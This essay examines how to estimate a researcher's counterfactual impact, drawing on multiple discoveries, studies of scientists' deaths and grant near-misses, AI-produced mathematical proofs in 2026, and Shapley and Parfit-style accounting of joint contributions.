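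Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge does not depend on particular individuals, but that its more specialized offshoots could easily have been different. He thinks the discoveries most dependent on particular people are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight. Few people try to make them, so if one gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else succeeds.

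Osamu Shimomura and his colleagues found green fluorescent protein in 1962 while studying how a jellyfish produces light. Few other people were working on that question, so few others were likely to have found the protein if they had not. Three decades later, biologists learned to attach it to other proteins to watch those proteins inside living cells, and it became one of the most widely used tools in biology. Several laboratories tried it as a marker at around the same time, so if one had failed, another would probably have succeeded.

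### When science split in two

The First World War cut scientists on the two sides off from each other. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences between the two sides largely stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. To see whether the two communities went on making the same discoveries, they measured how similar the titles of the two sides' papers were. As the war went on, American titles grew steadily less similar to those from Germany and its allies, relative to their similarity to other American titles. After the war the gap stopped growing, but it did not fully close.

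If both groups had been able to make the same discoveries, and were going to make them, their work would not have diverged so quickly. But titles only show what people worked on, so we can't learn from them what people failed to discover. The war also gave each side new problems of its own, which probably caused some of the divergence.

The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school of mathematics in Moscow, whose best-known student was Vladimir Arnold. Americans worked far less on the school's subjects than the size of their mathematical community would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When contacts opened up, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people there had done a great deal of work on such questions.

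A yearly chance of 2 to 3%, taken literally, would mean that most Soviet results of the previous two decades were new to Americans. Borjas and Doran find that Americans cited Soviet papers much more after the collapse of the Soviet Union. But the total number of American papers and the citations to them did not change much. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas had either already crossed the Iron Curtain or been discovered independently on both sides.

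Soviet and Western researchers did sometimes make the same discovery independently. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow both discovered NP-completeness, the central idea in the study of which problems computers can solve quickly. But this example, like those on Merton's list, was chosen because the discovery was duplicated, so it doesn't show how often duplication happens. Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that stayed unknown abroad and count how many had a Western equivalent.

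### The search for discoveries without rivals

In 2024 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked online for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. He thought researchers who want to make a large counterfactual difference should take these as their models. His own suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory and Einstein's special relativity.

Special relativity is a doubtful example of a discovery that depended on one person. Einstein later wrote that it had been ripe for discovery in 1905, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. General relativity, his theory of gravity, is a better example, even though the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at its equations at almost the same time, in November 1915. Hilbert was building on Einstein's earlier work, including the proposal that gravity is a curvature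 of space and time. He would probably have completed the theory at once if Einstein had stopped work that November, but he would have had nothing to complete if Einstein had stopped in 1907. Near-simultaneous discovery is therefore evidence that a scientist was replaceable only if the rival would have been working on the problem without that scientist's earlier contributions.

Another suggestion was logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published it in 2016. The person who suggested this example judged that nobody else had been close to the discovery. This is plausible, but very few people were working on the question, so the absence of rivals may reflect the size of the field more than the difficulty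 of the idea.

It is hard to show that a discovery had no rivals, because publishing it stops other people from looking. A discovery that almost everyone ignores avoids this problem. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance, based on experiments with peas, in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed. Biology carried on almost as if he had never published until 1900, when three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar findings. We can therefore see that other people took about 34 years longer than Mendel.

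On this evidence Mendel was decades ahead of everyone else. We can measure his lead because biologists neglected his work, but that neglect also meant he made little difference during those decades. Biologists did not use his laws until 1900, and by then others had found them too. His work gained 34 years if we count from publication, but perhaps almost no time if we count from when biologists began using the laws.

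Historians disagree about how much the three botanists of 1900 had understood before they read Mendel's paper. If they needed it to make sense of their own results, Mendel did speed up genetics, although probably by a few years rather than 34. His case is also weak evidence about λ for other discoveries, because biologists in 1866 were not looking for his laws and might have found them much sooner if they had been.

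### AI as the replacement

All the rates so far are for human rivals. In mathematics, AI has raised them enormously within a few months.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the problem, which dates from the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers that one can calculate from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. The additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grow only as a fixed power of the table's size n. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method this economical exists for the permanent, and both proofs confirm it. They differ in how many operations they show to be necessary:

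Anthropic: exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n))

OpenAI: exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n))

Here Ω means "at least some constant times". Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, and Anthropic's is somewhat stronger. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two releases were about six hours apart. At face value, then, Anthropic's contribution to a problem open for 47 years was to produce a result about six hours earlier, with a slightly better bound.

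But OpenAI may have found its proof some time before releasing it, since a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish when a competitor does. Or it may have tried the problem only because of something it heard. That had happened before. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

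One of these problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI announced results on it within hours of each other. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing about his work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called his allegations "false and inflammatory". If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI was in the same position as Hilbert, and its result is weaker evidence of what would have happened without Buckmaster.

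Aaronson's first impression was that the two VP ≠ VNP proofs use similar techniques, although RBC-Ukraine says parts of them differ. We should expect some similarity, because the two companies build their models in similar ways and train them on much of the same mathematics. This similarity matters if we ask what would have happened without advanced AI, since neither proof would then exist, but it doesn't make either company less replaceable by the other.

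OpenAI has also produced, more or less by accident, the kind of count that the old lists lacked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company gave about 4,000 open problems to one model and solved at least 372 of them, or 9%, within weeks. The average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by one of the company's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) adds that most of the solutions needed only a single prompt, and that the solved problems included 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics. The 9% solved within weeks compares with Clancy's figure of 10% in a year for an important idea.

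Other results soon followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Cautiously assuming that AI solves only OpenAI's 90 of the 500 leading problems in a whole year, λ would still be about 20%, or an average wait of five years. For a problem that would otherwise have waited a century on average, the share of its value that survives replacement falls from 75% to about 13%, at a discount rate of 3%. Even this rate may not last, because the remaining problems are probably harder than those solved first.

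AI also changes our estimate of what earlier mathematicians achieved. Someone who solved one of these problems in 2016 could reasonably have expected to be decades ahead of anyone else. If AI would have solved it in 2026, they brought the solution forward by at most ten years. Bostrom's argument that mathematicians could leave their less urgent questions to better-equipped successors looks much stronger than it did when he published it in 2014.

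Someone outside the companies with secret models could also have made the discovery. Aaronson describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife once spent about two years on it. The three researchers say the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone else with access to the model could have asked it the same question.

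People are unusually easy to replace in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof and the work doesn't require collecting physical specimens. The counts also cover only problems that mathematicians had already stated and considered important, and Clancy expects these to be the problems that someone else would most likely have solved. Soon after the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that the companies' approach risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. If they are right, people who think of good questions are still much harder to replace than people who solve famous problems.

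## Estimating a researcher's effect from deaths, near misses and expert judgement

Counts of multiple discovery give a rate for a whole field, so we can't use them to judge any one researcher. They also leave out how researchers affect other people's work, by giving colleagues ideas or deterring rivals. To measure these effects directly, we would have to remove researchers at random and see how everyone else's work changes. Sudden deaths come close to this, because the timing of a fatal heart attack is usually unrelated to how the victim's research was going.

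### Comparing two changes

It is not enough to look at a dead scientist's colleagues before and after the death. Researchers' output rises and falls over a career, and the number of journals keeps growing, so the colleagues' output would have changed anyway. Economists deal with this by a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the colleagues' output before and after the death. Then they find similar researchers whose own eminent collaborator is still alive, and measure their output over the same years. The change in this comparison group is the estimate of what would have happened to the colleagues without the death, so they subtract it:

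effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

T is the yearly output of the dead scientist's colleagues, and C is that of the comparison group. Suppose T rises from 20 units to 21, while C rises from 20 to 22.5. The colleagues produce more than before, but 1.5 units, or about 7%, less than we would have expected.

The method assumes that without the death the two groups would have changed in parallel, though they need not start at the same level. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the researcher lived. Economists therefore check whether the groups changed in parallel in the years before the death. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but some other event could still have affected only one group at the time of the death.

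In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) applied the method to American medical research. Of 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, 248 had died between 1979 and 2003 while still active and aged 67 or younger. The researchers excluded 136 whose deaths their colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 had died at an average age of 57 and had an average of 47 coauthors each on the staff of medical schools.

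The economists measured the coauthors' output by counting papers, with more weight for those in highly cited journals. After a star's death, this output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or by about 5% when papers written with the star were excluded. The loss took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors' output never recovered. Five per cent of the output of 47 people is what two or three average coauthors produce, and a count of the star's own publications would not include this contribution.

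The average coauthor had last published with the star nine years before the death, so the loss of joint projects probably doesn't explain the effect. Coauthors also didn't suffer more if the star had recently sat on a government grant panel, though they should have if stars mattered mainly for their connections. The coauthors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most. Those who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of a long list of authors, usually a sign of little contact, seem to have lost nothing. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, though they call the evidence for this circumstantial.

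### The field without its star

If a star scientist's ideas are hard to replace, the star's field should suffer too when the star dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Of these deaths, 185 were sudden and 229 followed a long illness. Scientists who were ill for a long time could have arranged their succession, but the main results held for both groups.

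This time the economists followed topics instead of people. They took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, used an algorithm to find other papers with similar words and keywords, and treated these as a small subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, had twelve such papers and so twelve subfields. One, on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related articles. The economists compared 3,076 subfields that had lost their star with 31,142 whose star was still alive. They left out the stars' own papers, so that a subfield would not seem to shrink just because its star had stopped writing.

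After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the gain outweighed the loss:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the direct estimate for all papers together, a 5.2% rise, which is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The extra papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the star's work. The increase was largest among papers that became very highly cited.

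The findings of 2008 and 2019 are compatible because *Superstar Extinction* follows people wherever they publish, while *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* follows topics regardless of who writes about them. When a star dies, coauthors lose a source of ideas, and outsiders have less reason to stay out of the star's subfield. The stars' eminence was apparently enough to deter outsiders, who arrived mainly in subfields whose star had been especially accomplished. The stars had not kept them out by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on a federal grant panel and only three had been journal editors.

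Growth in the subfield does not mean that science as a whole gained. The outsiders' total output stayed the same, so they must have given up work elsewhere. This is another example of the chain of displaced researchers, and to value the change we would have to know what work the outsiders left undone.

The outsiders' papers also roughly indicate how much researcher A's presence lowers λ, the rate at which others would find A's result. If other people's chances of success grow in proportion to the papers they publish, 8.6% more papers would raise a λ of 5% to about 5.4%. At a discount rate of 3%, the share of the result's value that survives replacement would then fall from 38% to 36%. This correction is small on average, but it may be larger for important discoveries because the outsiders' papers were highly cited.

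Neither study can show whether a particular discovery would have been lost. Suppose a star who died would have discovered a certain enzyme two years later. If nobody else discovers it, the economists cannot know that it is missing. If an outsider discovers it, it adds one paper to the total, as a paper on any other subject would. So the number of papers and citations can stay the same while their content changes completely.

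The death of a 60-year-old is also poor evidence of the value of what that person discovered at 30, because the field keeps those discoveries. The subfields that grew most were those in which the star's research was already losing momentum, so their growth doesn't show that they would have been better off without the star all along. In the 2008 paper, Azoulay and colleagues say that a full account must include the benefits the field received while the star was alive, and that they can think of no experiment that would capture this.

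More recently, Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied which coauthors lose most when a scientist dies. They followed about 9,000 coauthors of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. They measured the distance between two people's expertise by the journals in which each published, treating journals as close if they cite similar sources. Compared with coauthors at a middle distance, the closest published 11% fewer papers after the death, and the most distant published 13.5% fewer. When Si and Wang weighted the papers by how often their journals are cited, only the closest coauthors had a clear loss, of 18%.

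They suggest that close colleagues lose ideas, which harms their best work, and that distant colleagues finish fewer papers because they lose a specialist whose skills they lack, like the statistician in the earlier example. The loss to close colleagues agrees with *Superstar Extinction*. The idea that people in the middle lose least is less certain, because a test could not rule out a steady trend from close to distant (p = 0.16). Si and Wang also compared bereaved coauthors only with one another, so their results can show who lost more but not how much was lost overall.

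### Just above and just below the line

Deaths are rare, and most of the researchers in these studies were near the end of their careers. Grant competitions can show what happens near the start of a career. A near-miss comparison uses only the applicants who just passed the funding threshold and those who just failed it. Reviewers cannot measure promise very precisely, so luck largely determines which of these applicants pass. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would be misleading, because the winners were probably stronger applicants.

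The formal version is called a regression discontinuity design. Let s be an applicant's score, c the score needed to win, and Y some later outcome. The effect of the grant is the jump in the average outcome at the threshold:

effect at c = lim_{s↓c} E(Y | s) − lim_{s↑c} E(Y | s)

The first term is the average outcome as the score approaches the threshold c from above, and the second is the average as it approaches c from below. Ability should rise smoothly with the score, so it cannot cause a jump at c, but the grant can. The design fails if officials move their favourites above the threshold, or if something else also changes at c.

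Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this method to a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring further success. The programme suits the method because every winner in a competition scores higher than every loser. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

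| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers. Neighbouring applicants elsewhere in the ranking did not differ in this way, so the grant explains the gap better than ability does.

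Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. If they had applied at their own rate but had the winners' success rate, 18% would have won. So the difference in application rates explains roughly 30% to 50% of the gap, assuming the losers who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did.

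The grant had no measurable effect on the research, as publications and citations did not jump at the threshold. If this is right, a funder who credits the grant with everything a narrow winner later publishes is claiming far too much. A grant can transform one person's career while changing very little in the field, so the extra €180,000 is not evidence of scientific impact either. If the winner had not received that money, another applicant probably would have.

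But the estimate holds only near the threshold. The top-ranked applicant may have an idea that nobody else would pursue, or may be able to find money anywhere, and no rejected applicant is similar enough to serve as a comparison. We therefore can't conclude that the strongest winners would have published just as much without their grants. We also can't use the estimate to predict what would happen if the funder closed the programme, which might drive many young scientists out of research. The estimate is useful to a funder deciding whether to award one more grant, because that grant would go to someone near the threshold.

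A larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. It covered about 110,000 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won a later grant. This gap of 11 percentage points shrank to about 3 near the funding threshold, so most of it came from differences between the applicants. Winners again applied more often, but reviewers did not give them better scores. Most of these funders had no strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate the threshold. They also could not see whether losers had won grants from other funders.

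The same study shows that dropping people from a near-miss comparison can easily bias it. Earlier research had found that narrow losers who applied again later had been cited more in the meantime than narrow winners who applied again, which suggested that rejection had helped them. Traag and colleagues found the same pattern but doubt that rejection caused it. If losers apply again only when their work has gone well, while winners apply again regardless, the losers who reapply will look better than the winners who do, even if rejection had no effect. When they compared all the narrow winners and losers, including those who never reapplied, they found that the two groups were cited about equally after the first decision.

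Without a threshold, researchers can try to make winners and losers comparable by weighting them. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) did this for 814 finalists in competitions held by Britain's Medical Research Council, matching winners and losers on age, earlier publications and other recorded characteristics. Winners later received more research income but did not publish more, which agrees with the Dutch result. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, but there was no such difference among men. This method covers all the finalists, but it can't correct for anything the reviewers noticed that the database left out.

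Stavropoulou and Viney also excluded the 45 unsuccessful finalists, about one in ten, who had won an early-career award from another funder. This gives a cleaner comparison between having an award and having none, but to measure what its own decisions changed, the council should include these people in the baseline.

### Scoring a forecast about a world that never was

None of these methods works for a single discovery, so somebody has to judge what would have happened. That might be a historian, a grant officer, or a former fellow whose funder asks what they would have done without the fellowship.

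For ordinary forecasts, we can find out how good people's judgement is by keeping score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, a common penalty, known as the Brier score, is:

(p − x)²

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and emerging markets. The experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models, but they could at least find out that they had been wrong. If an expert says that researcher B had a 90% chance of making A's discovery within five years, there is no outcome to score the estimate against, so the expert can't learn from any error.

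Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. After a failure, reviewers may conclude that analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions, and make this a lesson for the future. This is a claim about something that didn't happen, and it may be wrong. In *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, describes a programme it set up to find better ways of making such claims. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the planned start. Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

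One can return a simulated world to an earlier moment, change one fact and run it again. Suppose we do this 100 times without A, and B makes the discovery within five years in 70 of the runs. A forecaster who gave B a probability p then has an average penalty of:

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

This is 0.21 for someone who said 70%, 0.27 for someone who said 95%, and 0.37 for someone who said 30%. The overconfident forecaster does worse than the accurate one, even though B usually succeeded. A single run would probably not have revealed this difference.

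Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a team in IARPA's tournament. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers says that people normally draw lessons from history by intuition, and that simulated games can be used to check those lessons. The article's example of a counterfactual question is what would have happened if Hitler had been born a girl.

Success in a simulation is only indirect evidence of skill with real history. The designers decide which causes operate, so a forecaster can improve by working out their rules, and the simulation may contain nothing like an unfinished manuscript or a rumour about a rival laboratory. It might be better to test experts on real questions that have an answer, such as how many more narrow winners than narrow losers of a Dutch grant would win a second one. An expert who did well on many such questions would deserve more trust about a single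 case, but knowing the average effect of a grant is different from knowing how close B was.

### Asking several experts

People who want to value research usually ask experts. In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere published an exercise in which six effective altruism researchers each spent an hour or two estimating the relative value of fifteen research works. They compared the works in pairs, judging how many times more valuable one was than the other. Their answers varied widely, for some works by orders of magnitude, and also depended on how the researchers were asked.

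Pairwise comparisons can at least be checked for consistency. If someone says work X is ten times as valuable as Y, and Y is ten times as valuable as Z, then X should be a hundred times as valuable as Z. If they say twenty instead, at least one of their answers is wrong. But answers can still be wrong when they are consistent or when everyone agrees on them.

When experts disagree this much, the average depends heavily on how one calculates it. If three of them value a work at 1, 10 and 100 units, the ordinary mean is 37, but the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 10. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the experts are answering different questions. One may be judging how useful a paper is, and another how much worse off the world would be without it. If somebody else would soon have written the paper, the second figure should be far lower, so averaging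 the two makes no sense.

### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who judges a past discovery already knows that somebody made it, so hindsight bias can make the discovery seem inevitable. Tetlock found this bias in the experts he studied, and it can greatly affect estimates of impact.

Suppose that before A solves a problem, an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone else will solve it in the next ten years. This corresponds to a λ of about 3.6%. After A succeeds, the expert misremembers the estimate as 60%, which corresponds to a λ of about 9.2%. At a discount rate of 3%, this error lowers the surviving share of A's result from 46% to 25%, which reduces A's estimated impact by almost half.

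Hindsight can also lead people to give A too much credit. Once they know that the result was important, they can easily forget the equally promising projects that came to nothing and mistake A's luck for foresight.

Tetlock also found self-serving biases in how experts reasoned about counterfactuals, and researchers judging their own work have a motive to believe that nobody else was close. But they can also underestimate their own contribution, because a scientist who fears rivals as much as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey did could easily conclude that someone else was about to publish.

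A funder can avoid some of these errors by asking several experts, when it awards a grant, how likely other people are to get the same result within five or ten years, and keeping the dated answers. These answers will be free of hindsight, but the experts will not yet have seen rival drafts and notebooks that may come to light later. The funder should therefore ask again afterwards, and any expert whose estimate has changed should be able to name the evidence that changed it.

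## When several people were each needed, or none was

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without each person on a project, we could not add up their individual effects to find the effect of the whole project. The sum might be several times too large, or zero for a project that achieved a great deal.

Suppose Victoria gives $1 million to effective animal charities. She would not have given the money without an organisation that persuades people to pledge part of their income, and she would have given it to an ineffective charity without an evaluator that recommended better ones. Victoria, the pledge organisation and the evaluator are jointly necessary, meaning that the effective charities would lose the $1 million if any one of them were missing. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. These impacts add up to $3 million, but the charities received only $1 million.

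The figures are consistent because each has its own baseline. To find Victoria's impact, we imagine a world in which the two organisations carry on without her. To find the evaluator's, we imagine one in which Victoria and the pledge organisation carry on without it. To find the impact of all three together, we remove them all at once, which also costs the charities $1 million. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the same point about a debate with three judges. If two of them vote for a debater, those two judges and the debater are each counterfactually responsible for the win.

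Overdetermination has the opposite effect, because the outcome would still occur if any one contributor were absent. Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* gives the example of Newton and Leibniz. Either would have invented calculus without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, although the world would have been worse off if neither had existed. The zeros are a simplification, since the two versions differed and much of today's notation comes from Leibniz. If a third person would have invented calculus thirty years later, the pair's combined impact is the value of having it thirty years sooner, not the whole value of calculus.

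For two people, we can calculate how far the sum will be out. Let v(A) be the value if only A acts, v(B) the value if only B acts, and v(AB) the value if both do, with zero if neither does. A's impact is v(AB) − v(B), and B's is v(AB) − v(A). Adding these and subtracting the pair's impact, v(AB), gives:

error in the sum = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)

The error is positive if A and B achieve more together than they would separately, and negative if they duplicate each other's work.

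| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | A's impact | B's impact | Sum | Pair's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Separate contributions | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Overdetermination | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Halving every impact would correct the first row, but it would make the second wrong and leave the third unchanged. The Shapley value gives A and B 5 each in every row.

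Researchers choose projects before they know who will succeed, so they need expected impacts, and these don't add up to the group's expected impact either. Suppose three teams try to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Together they have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one. But each team makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which has a probability of 12.5%. The three teams' expected impacts therefore add up to only 37.5% of the value of a vaccine.

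If a vaccine is worth three times the cost of one attempt, each team's expected return is 0.375 times its cost, so it seems that each should give up. If all three did, there would be no vaccine, even though one team working alone would have an expected return of 1.5 times its cost. The 12.5% is correct only while the other two teams carry on, so it must be recalculated when one gives up. If the teams decide one after another, the first gives up, the second also gives up because its expected return is now 0.75 times its cost, and the third carries on, which is the best result at these prices.

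### Alice, Bob and the better pair of projects

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, devised a case in which counterfactual impact seems to lead people to the wrong choice. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, each has an impact of 15, because neither could have funded it alone. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each has an impact of 10, but together they produce 20 units instead of 15.

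Assuming that P is worthless if half-funded, the totals are:

| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives to P** | 15 | 10 |
| **Alice gives to Q** | 10 | 20 |

If both are giving to P and Alice alone switches to Q, the total falls from 15 to 10. If they are funding Q and R and Alice alone switches to P, the total falls from 20 to 10. So neither donor has a reason to switch alone in either arrangement. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise their counterfactual impact will end up with the total of 15, but this is true only if they start by both giving to P and cannot coordinate.

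What Alice should do depends on what she expects of Bob. Let q be the probability that he gives to P. Then her two options have these expected totals:

Alice gives to P: 15q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 5q

Alice gives to Q: 10q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 10q

Q is better unless q is more than two thirds. If Alice has no idea what Bob will do, she should fund Q. If Bob reasons the same way, they reach the best outcome without speaking. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back, she should complete P.

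Alice's impact is 15 if, without her contribution, Bob would have left his money in P, which could not then have gone ahead. If he would have moved it to R, the world without her gift to P would have had 10 units, and her impact is 5. That is less than the 10 she would add by funding Q, so on a correct calculation she should fund Q. The baseline therefore has to include what Bob would have done if he had learned that Alice was funding something else.

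In a larger version of Sempere's example, twenty people can either work on one project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10, for a total of 200. But if only one person leaves the joint project, the group loses 100 and gains only 10. At least eleven people have to leave together for the total to rise above 100, unless the others notice that the project can no longer succeed and leave as well. A research team whose members are all indispensable could be stuck in the same way, with each member rightly believing that the project would fail without them.

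### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), lists the Share-of-the-Total View as the first of his "five mistakes in moral mathematics". This view gives each person an equal share of the total, so that the figures add up.

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. Four other people are available. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. On the Share-of-the-Total View, you should join them, because your share of a hundred miners saved by five people is twenty, which is more than ten. The ten people would then die, even though the four could have saved the miners without you.

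One could revise the view by subtracting from your share whatever you take from other people's. If you join the other four, each of their shares falls from 25 miners to 20. That total reduction of 20 cancels your own share of 20, so the revised view implies that you should save the ten instead.

This revision fails in the Second Rescue Mission, where only four people, including you, can reach the platform, and the lift needs all four. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere on your own. Your share of the hundred miners is 25, and joining the other three doesn't reduce their shares, so on the revised view you should save the fifty. The hundred miners would then die, and fifty fewer people would be saved overall. Parfit therefore adds any increase you cause in other people's shares. The other three would save nobody without you and 25 each with you, so your total is 25 + 75 = 100.

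Parfit's corrections lead back to counterfactual impact. Suppose n rescuers including you save T people, and the others would have saved T′ without you. Your share, plus the change you make in the shares of the other n − 1, is:

T/n + (n − 1) × [T/n − T′/(n − 1)] = T − T′

The number of rescuers no longer affects how many lives each is credited with saving. Parfit accepted that, in the second mission, each of the four counts as saving all hundred miners, though "not by himself, but with the help of the others".

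He also thought that counterfactual impact leaves something out. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made the man worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Sempere gives a similar example about GPT-2, an early language model. If ten people each make and release a copy, and the first release does all the damage, none of the ten has made any difference.

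In 1984, Parfit answered that we should also ask what people do together. An act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, or right because it is one of a set that together help someone. To exclude bystanders, he defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the result by all acting differently. X and Y qualify, but X, Y and Fred Astaire don't. But in his Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on a platform that needs only four. The rescue fails if any two of them stay away, so there are ten smallest groups rather than one, and Parfit saw that the definition needed more work.

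Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to group effects. If X and Y each expected to kill the man, each acted wrongly given what he had reason to believe, whatever difference he actually made. The draft also distinguishes two ways people can miss the best outcome. On a "lower peak", anyone who changes course alone makes things worse, as Alice would by leaving P while Bob stayed. In a "flat valley", one person's change makes no difference, as when far too few people vote. Trying for the better outcome in a flat valley makes nothing worse and might succeed if others try too, so an ordinary calculation of expected value already favours it.

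Philosophers still disagree about the earlier view. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson argues that people who judge acts by their consequences need only consider the effects of single acts. Ben Eggleston agrees with Parfit's 1984 view that they should look further, but thinks Parfit's way of doing so makes mere participation matter, which is hard to combine with rejecting shares. The question about groups is useful for research whoever is right about wrongdoing. OpenAI and Anthropic each brought the proof of VP ≠ VNP forward by perhaps a few hours, but adding those hours together would badly underestimate what the two companies did.

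### Counting the same donation several times

Organisations that report their impact to donors have the same counting problem. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared the effective altruism movement to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, whose separate disease teams could each count the same death. A staff member added up the deaths from malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country and got more than the country's total deaths.

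Savoie imagined someone who discovers effective altruism through one organisation, signs pledges with two others and then donates $1,000 through GiveWell. If each of the four organisations spent $500 on reaching this person, each can report raising $2 for every $1 spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Defenders of counterfactual impact reply that there is nothing wrong with claims that add up to more than 100%. Each figure measures the difference one organisation made, so the sum doesn't measure the difference all four made together. The figures are not shares of a total, as deaths by cause are meant to be. If a project worth $1 billion would fail without a small final effort from you, the effort is worth making, however many people contributed before you. If you counted only a billionth of the benefit as yours, you would decline to spend $2 to complete the project.

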